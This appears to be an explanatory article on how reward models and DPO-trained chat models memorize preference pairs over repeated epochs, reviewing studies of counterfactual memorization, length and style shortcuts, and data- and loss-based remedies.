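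Leaving out one example at a time would take far too much computation. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated that it would require millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so each run left out many examples at once. This still took 2,000 runs for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and 4,000 for the smaller CIFAR-100. They also tried retraining only a network's last layer, which takes less computation. They found 38 CIFAR-100 images with memorization above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

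### Why a model may need to memorize rare cases

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model sometimes has to memorize labels to reach the best possible accuracy on new data. He treats a dataset as a mixture of many small groups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, so the dataset contains many groups with only one example. If the model can't predict that example's label from the other groups, it can fit the label only by memorizing it.

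Memorizing the label helps if the group makes up about $1/n$ of the data, because new members will then appear often enough to matter. If the group is much rarer, memorizing it barely helps. One example isn't enough to tell how common its group is, so a learner can't memorize the useful labels without memorizing the useless ones too. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the tenth most common group is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

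The argument supports memorizing only some labels. When a mislabeled example belongs to a common group, the other members reveal the correct label, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. Noise also reduces the benefit of memorizing rare examples, because that benefit is proportional to how much more likely the given label is than the alternative. If a label has an 84% chance of matching the majority view, as with InstructGPT's contractors under the simple assumption made earlier, the difference is 84 − 16 = 68 points, so about two thirds of the benefit remains. If people split evenly on a question, the difference is zero and memorizing the label has no benefit.

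Experiments on images support the argument. Feldman and Zhang found memorization of at least 0.3 for about 32% of the ImageNet training examples. Removing those examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. In *Memorisation Cartography* (2023), Dankers, Titov and Hupkes found a similar pattern in machine translation, where the most strongly memorized examples contributed most to translation quality. However, preference labels are noisier than image labels or translations, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorization can hurt performance when many labels are wrong.

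A preference pair can be rare even if its topic is common. The user may have wanted a one-word answer but got a long one, may have preferred a refusal to a helpful answer, or may have tastes that differ from other users'. Memorizing such a pair helps only if similar comparisons come up again and people decide them the same way.

### Twenty-five reward models per dataset

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) applied this measure to reward models. They used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, two datasets in which people talk with language models and judge the answers.

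| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,400 | 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Source of the answers | 21 models on the first turn, then only the winner | One model throughout |
| What users provide | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer | The best of four answers |
| Held-out accuracy after one epoch | 65% | 72% |
| Held-out accuracy after three epochs | 63% | 69% |

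All the main reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. Verhoeven and colleagues first trained it for one epoch with SFT on the chosen answers, then for three epochs on the pairs. They used LoRA, which trained 22.5 million added parameters, about 2% of the total. Earlier studies they cite found that LoRA leads to less memorization than training the full network to the same performance, so a reward model trained without LoRA might well memorize more.

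Validation loss and accuracy were best after one epoch, consistent with the usual one-epoch rule. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for longer to study memorization, as Dankers and colleagues had done. Even longer runs did substantially worse on validation data.

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 models on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and left out for 5. They split the data by user so that no model was trained on some of a person's judgments and tested on others. All of a user's pairs, about 41 in PRISM and about 178 in Community Alignment, were therefore included or left out together. As a result, the measured difference between models trained with and without a pair includes whatever the models learned about that user's tastes from the other pairs. In Community Alignment, each chosen answer also appears in three pairs, one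 for each rejected answer. Verhoeven and colleagues consider it unlikely that they mistook learning about users for memorization of pairs, because memorization varies much more within users than between them. But knowledge of a user's tastes could help with only some of that user's pairs, so this variation does not rule out the mistake.

Each pair's memorization value also depends on only five models trained without that pair. If $p$ varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value based on 20 runs with the pair and 5 without it has a standard error of about 0.10. Dankers and colleagues used 40 models, each trained on half the data, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the values from the first 20 and the last 20. When Zhang and colleagues compared separate groups of models, the rankings of examples began to stabilize at about 96 models per group. The reward-model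 study's averages over thousands of pairs are therefore more reliable than its values for individual pairs.

### What the drops in training loss show

In all 25 runs on PRISM, the training loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch. During the first epoch, the model computes the loss on each batch before training on it, so the training loss is in effect a loss on new data. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every pair. A general rule would help about equally with the last pairs of one epoch and the first pairs of the next, so it would not cause a sudden drop. The drop suggests that the model does better on these pairs because it has already trained on them.

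Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, tested this explanation after seeing similar drops in a language model trained on multiple-choice science questions. They repeated the questions in the same order and raised and lowered the learning rate within each epoch. In the second epoch, the loss fell sharply on questions the model had first been trained on at a high learning rate. The loss was higher on questions from the end of the first epoch, when the learning rate was low and the model could memorize less. General improvement would not depend on the learning rate used when the model was first trained on each question.

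Part of such a drop can come from the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. In *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, Liu and Ma (2024) studied runs in which the loss fell at the start of each epoch and then rose gradually until the next. The pattern was strongest with Adam, a close relative of the optimizer that Verhoeven and colleagues used, and almost vanished when the order of the data stayed fixed. Reshuffling places some examples from the end of one epoch at the start of the next, so the model trains on them again almost immediately. Liu and Ma conclude that the pattern is not necessarily a sign of overfitting.

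Verhoeven and colleagues extended five of their runs to ten epochs, and average loss continued to drop. They conclude that the models had memorized all the training pairs, but a drop in average loss doesn't show that every pair was memorized. Counterfactual memorization is better evidence because it compares models at the same stage of training that were trained on different sets of users. By that measure, strongly memorized pairs were rare, and most pairs had a high probability whether or not the model had trained on them.

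### Linking memorization to features of the pairs

To find out what the memorized pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues computed 84 features for each answer, including its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They used language models and other automatic tools for most of the labeling. They also added information about the users and about which model wrote each answer. They then trained a small network to predict three values for each pair: its average probability with training, its average probability without training, and its memorization. Finally, they used a standard method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

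The table gives the average size of the contribution from the most important groups of features. The numbers are for comparison and are not probabilities.

| Dataset | Feature group | With training | Without training | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM | How strongly the user preferred one answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
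| PRISM | Compliance and related behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community | How strongly users preferred one answer | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community | User background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Together, the features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise from the small number of runs. The features' contributions are associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues do not present them as causes. For example, if a popular model also writes longer answers, the network's results may attribute an effect of length to the model's identity, or the reverse. Showing that a feature causes memorization would require an intervention, such as changing that feature in the training pairs and retraining.

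### Pairs with a clear favorite

PRISM users scored every answer, so the difference between two scores shows how strongly the user preferred one of them. Verhoeven and colleagues call this the user margin, to distinguish it from the reward model's own margin. For pairs in the training data, the probability of the correct label rose steadily with the user margin. For held-out pairs, it hardly changed, except at the extremes. The models therefore memorized pairs with a clear favorite more than pairs with similar scores.

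Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memory. They think a reward model should use general rules for obvious comparisons and save memorization for difficult or controversial ones. They suggest that enlarging the margins on clear-cut pairs safely reduces the training loss but doesn't improve performance on new data.

The plain Bradley-Terry loss gives no direct reason to favor these pairs, since its slope depends only on the reward model's margin. But the loss for PRISM contained the user margin as well. Verhoeven and colleagues sorted the user margins into four bins with values $u$ of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, following the recipe for Llama 2, in which the loss is

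$$L = -\log \sigma(m - u)$$

A pair in the top bin needs a margin one point larger than a pair in the bottom bin to reach the same loss. If training brings both to a loss of 0.31, their margins are 2 and 1, and the probabilities of their labels are 0.88 and 0.73. The loss function alone could thus produce a difference of 0.15 in the training score. (Verhoeven and colleagues print the term with a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect, but Llama 2's developers subtract it.)

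The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, which has no user scores and therefore had no such term in its loss. The PRISM loss therefore cannot be the whole explanation. However, the estimate of the user margin in Community Alignment has a different weakness. It comes from cases where several users judged the same answers, and users began with a ready-made prompt only about 2% of the time. A low margin there means that users disagreed, and conflicting labels keep the training score low however the model uses its capacity.

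Feldman's argument also gives a reason to doubt that this memory is misallocated. Memorizing a label is more useful when other people are likely to agree with it, and they are least likely to agree on close calls. If a pair has a clear favorite that the model cannot predict without training on that pair, it could be a rare, reliable case worth memorizing. The objection of Verhoeven and colleagues would hold for clear-cut pairs that a general rule could have covered, but their experiment does not separate those from the rare ones.

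### Who wrote the answer and who judged it

On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which of the 21 language models had written the two answers. The reward models' input did not include the language models' names, so the reward models must have relied on differences in style and behavior. The reward models' average scores ranked the language models in nearly the same order as the users' scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order.

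This preference for certain models worked as a general rule, and the memorized pairs were mostly exceptions to it. When an unpopular model's answer had beaten a popular one's, reward models that hadn't trained on the pair often got it wrong, while those that had trained on it did much better. Pairs that follow the rule need little memorization because reward models rank them correctly even without training on them. High counterfactual memorization can therefore reveal a shortcut by identifying the pairs that contradict it.

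It is fair to call model identity a shortcut, though it may also carry real information. Some of the 21 models probably write better answers, and favoring them raises accuracy on held-out pairs from the same pool. This preference becomes a problem when the reward model must score answers from a new model or compare two answers from the same model. Even training scores fell when both answers came from the same model. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire models or groups of users when testing, since a random held-out set contains the same artifacts as the training data.

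One model wrote every answer in Community Alignment, so that clue was missing. In this dataset, user background was the second most important feature group for memorization, mainly because of users with no more than a secondary education. The reward models did worse on these users' pairs even after training on them, and much worse without that training. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics, but found that almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had organized to reach people with less education. The researchers conclude that the models memorized an artifact of recruitment.

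The data can hardly separate the effect of recruitment from that of education, because about 13% of all users joined in the second wave with at most a secondary education and only about 1% joined in that wave with more. If less educated users want something different from an answer, their labels contain real information about human preferences. The models may also have learned the tastes of individual users rather than anything about the wave as a whole, since the data are split by user and holding one out removes about 178 pairs from training.

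### Exceptions to length and compliance

Length, complexity and compliance mattered more for pairs outside the training data than for pairs inside it. On PRISM, the models generally scored longer, more complex answers higher, a bias also seen in other reward models. They also favored answers that complied with the request. When users' preferences matched these tendencies, the models ranked the pair correctly without having trained on it. They often had to train on the exceptions to rank them correctly. Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as overgeneralization, with the exceptions memorized one by one.

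The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain why reward models memorize exceptions to the length rule more. When the rule gives an exception a margin of −2, its initial gradient is about seven times as large as that of a pair at +2. However, some of the difference in measured memorization is a ceiling effect, because pairs that models already rank correctly have little room to improve. The higher importance of these features without training is better evidence for overgeneralization than the memorization values.

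The pattern is less clear in Community Alignment. Models predicted held-out pairs better when the chosen answer had more tokens, but worse when it had longer sentences. The evidence on refusals comes almost entirely from PRISM, where only one of the two answers was an outright refusal in 1.65% of pairs, compared with about 0.01% in Community Alignment.

One result is evidence against the worry that reward models favor flattery. Verhoeven and colleagues checked whether each answer accepted the user's framing of a question without challenge. In both datasets, when only the chosen answer accepted the framing, models did worse on held-out pairs and memorization was higher. These reward models had to memorize cases where users preferred an uncritical answer, so they had not learned a general rule favoring such answers.

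To analyze the pairs without relying on the 84 chosen features, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the differences between answers into a small set of recurring patterns, and had GPT-5 describe each pattern. On PRISM, pairs that models ranked correctly with or without training tended to have long, neutral, compliant chosen answers. The most strongly memorized pairs had brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word. Pairs on political controversies had middling scores both with and without training, as expected when the preferred answer depends on who is asking. On Community Alignment, the method found few clear differences.

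On PRISM, the rare cases that reward models memorize include non-English answers and short answers that win. Models did much worse on non-English answers than on others when they hadn't trained on the pair, but no worse when they had. Some of this memory could be useful, because users do sometimes want a one-word answer or one in another language. A reward model that has only learned to prefer longer answers has to memorize each case where a short one wins, but it wouldn't need to if it had learned when brevity is appropriate.

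### A larger model and more epochs

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the study with Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three times as many parameters, using 8 runs with each pair and 2 without it. On PRISM, the values for individual pairs correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model had slightly higher training scores and slightly more memorization, but was not much better on unseen pairs. These results make it less likely that the findings are specific to one very small model. But the larger model belongs to the same family and was trained on the same labels, so the replication can't resolve the questions about the user margin or the division by user. Verhoeven and colleagues also acknowledge that the results don't extend to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

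The study measured memorization only after three epochs, which is its main gap on the question of repetition. Average memorization almost certainly grew between the first epoch and the third. Feldman showed that average memorization equals the gap between training and held-out accuracy, and held-out accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points while the training loss kept dropping. But we can't tell from this which labels the model memorized in the extra passes. It might have memorized exceptions to the length rule in the first pass and mostly clear-cut pairs later, or the clear-cut pairs first and the exceptions later.

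Zhang and colleagues tracked memorization over time in language models with 112 million parameters, trained from scratch for up to 60 epochs. Memorization of news articles grew steadily with the number of epochs. It rose at every stage for about 59% of the articles, and noise or early instability could explain any significant declines. Memorization never rose above 0.1 for only 0.5% of the articles, but it never rose above 0.2 for 85% of them. Extra epochs therefore caused a little memorization of almost all articles and a great deal of memorization of a small minority.

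Memorization might develop differently in reward models than in language models, because reward models start from a pretrained network and learn from only one label per pair, whereas a language model learns to predict every token of an article. Measuring memorization after each epoch in the same 25 runs would show how it develops and require no additional training.

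## Whether repetition strengthens reliance on surface features

Extra epochs give a reward model more chances to fit exceptions to the rule that longer answers win. It can memorize each exception separately, which leaves the rule intact, or learn why the shorter answer won. Experiments with images show both outcomes. The outcome depends largely on how easily the network can tell individual examples apart and how many exceptions there are. Experiments on preference data have not settled whether reliance on length grows with each epoch, but they show that it can persist after several.

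### How a shortcut can survive further training

In the village example, labelers prefer candid answers, which admit uncertainty and are usually longer. Suppose that early in training a reward model gives an answer 3 points for being the longer of the pair and 0.5 for being the candid one. When the candid answer is longer, the margin m is 3.5 and the weight of the pair's gradient, σ(−m), is 0.03. When the candid answer is shorter, the margin is −2.5 and the weight is 0.92, about 30 times as large.

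The model can correct an exception by giving 5 more points to candor in general or by adding 5 points to that one pair. Both changes raise the margin to 2.5 and cut the pair's weight to 0.08, so the training loss on the pair is the same. But if the model has only stored the pair, a new exception still has a margin of −2.5, and the candid answer gets a probability of 0.08. The stored exceptions now push the model only weakly toward candor, so another epoch does little to change the rule.

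This account assumes that networks learn common, simple patterns before they memorize. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tested that order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small labeled images. The researchers trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the networks got many of the same images right every time and many others wrong every time, which is consistent with learning shared patterns. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. When the researchers randomly labeled 20% to 80% of the training images, accuracy on validation images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

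The simple pattern can just as easily be a shortcut as a principle, and Arpit and colleagues did not try to distinguish between the two. Their networks also started from random parameters, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which may already represent candor well enough for the reward model to learn it quickly.

### When memorizing exceptions is the easier fit

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied data with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, hair color correlates with gender. The researchers varied model size rather than the number of epochs, and measured error on the group where it was highest. They weighted rare groups, such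 as waterbirds on land, more heavily in the loss so that every group counted equally.

On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images and 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. The largest networks classified every training image correctly but misclassified more than 60% of the test images in their worst group, although their average error was lower. They had fitted the training images from rare groups using patterns that did not carry over to new images.

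Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples each rule leaves to memorize. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, length predicts 90% of the labels, and the model's imperfect grasp of the principle predicts 80%. To fit every label, the model must memorize 1,000 pairs if it uses length and 2,000 if it uses the principle. The researchers prove that, in a simplified linear model, the solution with the smallest weights can favor the shortcut for this reason. Gradient descent approaches that solution, up to scale, as the number of updates grows, whether or not the rare groups get extra weight. Extra weight on the rare groups can therefore lose its effect if training continues long enough.

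Length is a much weaker shortcut than this argument requires. The theorem assumes the shortcut holds for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples, but preferring the longer answer matches only 55.7% to 63.1% of the labels in the three preference datasets that *A Long Way to Go* examines. A model that used length alone would have to memorize more than a third of the pairs. In simulations, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models no longer did worse on rare groups when exceptions made up half the data. The counting argument may apply better to a combination of surface features that predicts most labels.

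### When more training reaches the principle

A model does not always keep relying on a shortcut as it trains longer. For *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) generated data in which one feature determines the label and a shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. They made the shortcut's signal five times as strong as the other feature's so that the model would learn the shortcut sooner. In one version, each example also had its own random features, which the model could use to recognize it.

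In both versions the model learned the shortcut first. Without the random features, it couldn't memorize the exceptions, so its errors on them kept changing the shared rule until it relied on the true feature and classified new exceptions correctly. With the random features, the model memorized the exceptions, its training loss fell to zero, and it continued to fail on new exceptions. Stopping early would have hurt the model without random features and made little difference to the other model's reliance on the shortcut.

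Preference data resembles the second case because almost every answer contains wording that identifies it. This makes memorization possible, but not necessarily harmful. In a separate experiment, Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy data and varied the size of the random features. The model learned the true curve and memorized only the remaining noise when these features were small, but relied on them more and learned the curve only partly when they were ten times as large. By analogy, a reward model that has already learned to score candor highly might memorize a few wrong labels and still do so, while one that memorizes pairs too readily might never learn to.

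### Why fewer epochs do not remove a shortcut

Stopping after one epoch limits the number of exceptions a model stores, but it doesn't determine what the model learns instead. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) gives the clearest evidence, although it limits memorization with weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters toward zero, rather than with fewer epochs. Strong weight decay kept networks from fitting every training image, but with the ordinary loss, accuracy on the worst group was still only 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. Training on that group's loss with the same weight decay raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and 86.7%.

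Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks, which did comparatively well on rare groups only when the loss gave those groups extra weight. With the ordinary loss, networks of every size did badly on them. Limiting memorization therefore helps against a shortcut when the loss also gives enough weight to the exceptions.

*What You See is What You Get* (2022) varied training time and found that, on CelebA, longer training widened the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group. The widening could begin very early. This suggests that extra passes make networks memorize more of the rare examples. It doesn't show that the networks relied more on the shortcut, because the gap would also widen if only training accuracy rose.

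Extra epochs can still make a shortcut, such as favoring length, more harmful in reinforcement learning. If they inflate all the reward model's scores, each additional word raises the score by more, and training pushes the policy harder toward long answers unless the developer rescales the scores.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

*A Long Way to Go* measured that incentive on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one answer under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful. The researchers tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, then grouped answers from before and after tuning by length, in 20-token ranges. They treated reward gains within each group as improvements unrelated to length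 and attributed the rest of the gain to longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

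WebGPT's labels favor longer answers the least, yet length explains almost all of the reward gain on WebGPT. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length before tuning, so length had less room to raise the reward. Tripling the KL penalty kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average, but length still explained about 85% of the smaller gain. This suggests that the bias comes mainly from the reward model rather than from the strength of the reinforcement learning.

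For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest score to answers of a chosen length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. Language models standing in for human judges rated the resulting policies about as highly as those trained with a learned reward. A preference for long answers, which these judges may have, can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won fewer comparisons (48% against 56%). Training for length with a KL penalty evidently changed the answers in other ways too, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

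A longer answer can also be better because it contains more information, so the 98% on WebGPT does not measure wasted words. The direction of the bias also depends on the labels. When the researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness judgments, it tended to score shorter answers higher, with a correlation of about −0.3, and tuning against it did not lengthen the answers.

### What reward models learned over five epochs

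To see where the length bias came from, the researchers trained reward models for five epochs, recorded the margin of every training pair, and averaged each pair's margins from the second epoch onward. Most pairs had an average margin close to zero, and their margins changed little during training, so the models never learned to rank most pairs confidently.

In most pairs with large positive margins, the longer answer had won. In nearly all pairs with large negative margins, the shorter answer had won, but the model confidently chose the longer one. The model remained wrong about these pairs even after training on them repeatedly.

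That result conflicts with the simple account in which models memorize the exceptions and then have no reason to learn anything else. The models kept the shortcut even though exceptions with large negative margins still produced large gradients against it. The paper suggests that the models could not find clear features in most of the data and relied on length instead. By contrast, the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM for three epochs often ranked exceptions to the length rule correctly, but only if they had trained on those pairs. The results may differ partly because of the labels, models and training settings, and an average over four epochs could also hide some memorization in the last one.

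Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the margins that varied least between epochs. On Stack and RLCD, the pairs whose margins varied most tended to have correct, confident rankings, which suggests that the models were learning something besides length. But the researchers did not report the correlation between length and reward after each epoch, so the experiment can't show whether repetition strengthened the models' reliance on length. Held-out accuracy had barely fallen by the fifth epoch, but it can't show this either, because length also helps on held-out pairs from the same source.

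### Measuring surface features with rewritten answers

A direct test changes one surface feature of an answer and keeps the rest as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the general effects of rewriting for an effect of the feature. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair.

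Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference pairs chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The models' preference for lists, however, mostly matched people's. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

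Part of this bias may come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of Skywork pairs where only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify slight patterns in their data. One weakness of their comparison is that the people who judged the rewritten answers did not supply the Skywork labels. The rewrites also made each feature unusually noticeable, which may have changed how people reacted to it.

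The study doesn't vary the number of epochs. The researchers downloaded the four reward models already trained and used three epochs in all their own fine-tuning runs. Running the same test after each epoch would show whether the preference for jargon or length grows with repetition. *DynaCF* (2026) argues for diagnosing shortcuts during training in this way, because many existing methods only test for features that researchers chose in advance.

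### Remedies in the data

Training on the same pairs again adds no new evidence about what the labelers wanted. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data can be consistent with both the true reward and incorrect alternatives. One group of remedies therefore changes the data so that surface features predict fewer of the labels.

The simplest method is to balance the data by length. *A Long Way to Go* removed pairs until the longer answer won about as often as it lost, for each size of length difference. It also tried adding 25% more pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right prompt beats a chosen answer to a different prompt. These pairs reward relevance, and the preferred answer is often the shorter one. A third method kept only pairs that an earlier reward model had ranked with low confidence. The table shows held-out accuracy, followed by the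 correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

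Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model had learned little apart from length. Balancing worked better on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons. Some loss of accuracy is expected because preferring longer answers still improves accuracy on the held-out pairs, and balancing leaves less training data.

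Balancing can do less harm when the true feature is easy to learn. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training images to make the groups equal in size. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with extra weight on rare groups. Exceptions to the shortcut made up half of the smaller dataset, so using the shortcut no longer reduced how much the network had to memorize.

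Adding mismatched answers reduced the length correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. The resulting policies had mixed results, winning 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. *RRM* (2024) also uses data augmentation, based on a causal analysis of how reward models fail to distinguish features that depend on the prompt from artifacts that don't. It reports better test accuracy and better policies.

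Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added counterfactual pairs aimed at one feature at a time. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The 3-point drop for length was well within the margin of error.

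Disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and for agreement with the user, though these changes were also within the margin of error. The models had not favored either feature more than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further against both. Counterfactual pairs can thus teach a model to penalize a feature everywhere, when it should learn to use the feature where it helps.

### Remedies in the loss and the network

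Bayat and colleagues leave the data alone and change the loss. They first train two networks on different halves of the data, so that each can predict labels it hasn't trained on. The main model then trains with these held-out predictions added to its own. For a preference pair, the loss would be

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(m + \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

where $q$ is the held-out probability of the actual label. Suppose that length predicts 88% of the labels and the held-out networks have learned only length. Then $q$ is 0.88 for pairs that fit the rule and 0.12 for exceptions. At a margin of zero, the first kind has a gradient weight of 0.12 and the second 0.88. The many weak pushes toward length exactly cancel the few strong pushes against it, so the main model has no initial reason to learn length. It can still learn candor, because both kinds of pair favor that.

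Without group labels, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA. The gains were much smaller on two text datasets, from 67.9% to 73.0% on MultiNLI and from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments. For preference data, the method has the opposite weakness to soft labels, because it gives more weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label, even when the label is wrong.

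The hidden-state method of Yang and colleagues trains the network to keep predicting the text of chosen answers, leaving the labels and their weights unchanged. After two epochs on 400,000 pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source was 73.2% with the method and 72.1% without it. The gain was larger on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with different prompts and answers, where accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. With 40,000 training pairs, the gain on that test was larger still, from 70.3% to 78.7%.

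Better accuracy on unfamiliar data suggests less reliance on patterns specific to the training set, but Yang and colleagues did not measure any particular shortcut. On Chat-Hard, a difficult part of RewardBench where guessing gets 50%, an ordinary reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 37.3% after training on 40,000 pairs and 38.0% after training on 400,000, with ten times as many updates. The hidden-state method raised the second figure only to 42.1%, still worse than guessing. Two of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied came from this method's GRM series, but the study reports only averages over the four, so it doesn't show whether those two relied less on surface features than the others.

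## Direct preference optimization over several epochs

DPO has no separate reward model, so any effect of repetition on the margins is an effect on the policy itself. In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe one of the method's early successes, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that had plainly overfitted. It ordered all its training pairs correctly after one epoch of DPO, but they kept training, and the version with the best chat scores had gone through the pairs three times.

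Zephyr started from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model. Tunstall and colleagues first ran SFT for one epoch on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. They then ran DPO with 32 pairs per batch, β at 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so one epoch had 2,000 updates and three had 6,000. They used no weight decay, a setting that also matters for late generalization.

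The table compares four ways of training the model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the model's answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
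| The same, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| The same, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of a little over 1 point, so the 4.5-point gain from one to three epochs of DPO is probably not just chance in the choice of questions. More exposure to the chosen answers doesn't explain the gain either, because training the model to imitate those answers for one epoch made it worse on both tests.

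However, longer DPO training lowered performance when the model had first gone through more than one epoch of SFT. Tunstall and colleagues don't explain this. The extra SFT may have overfitted the model to its demonstrations before DPO used that model as both its starting point and its reference.

Even with perfect training accuracy, a DPO policy may assign some rejected answers a higher probability than the chosen ones. Accuracy normally counts the pairs with a positive margin, which means that training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If the reference model strongly favored the rejected answer, that increase may be too small to reverse the order. Margins also keep growing after they turn positive, so the second and third epochs could still change the policy, although this doesn't explain why the changes helped.

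### GPT-4 as labeler and judge

GPT-4 rated the answers in Zephyr's training data and also judged both chat benchmarks. A policy that learned GPT-4's preferences more thoroughly with each epoch would score higher on both benchmarks, whether those preferences concerned substance or style. Tunstall and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study and warn that GPT-4 favors long answers that may be wrong and models that learned from its outputs.

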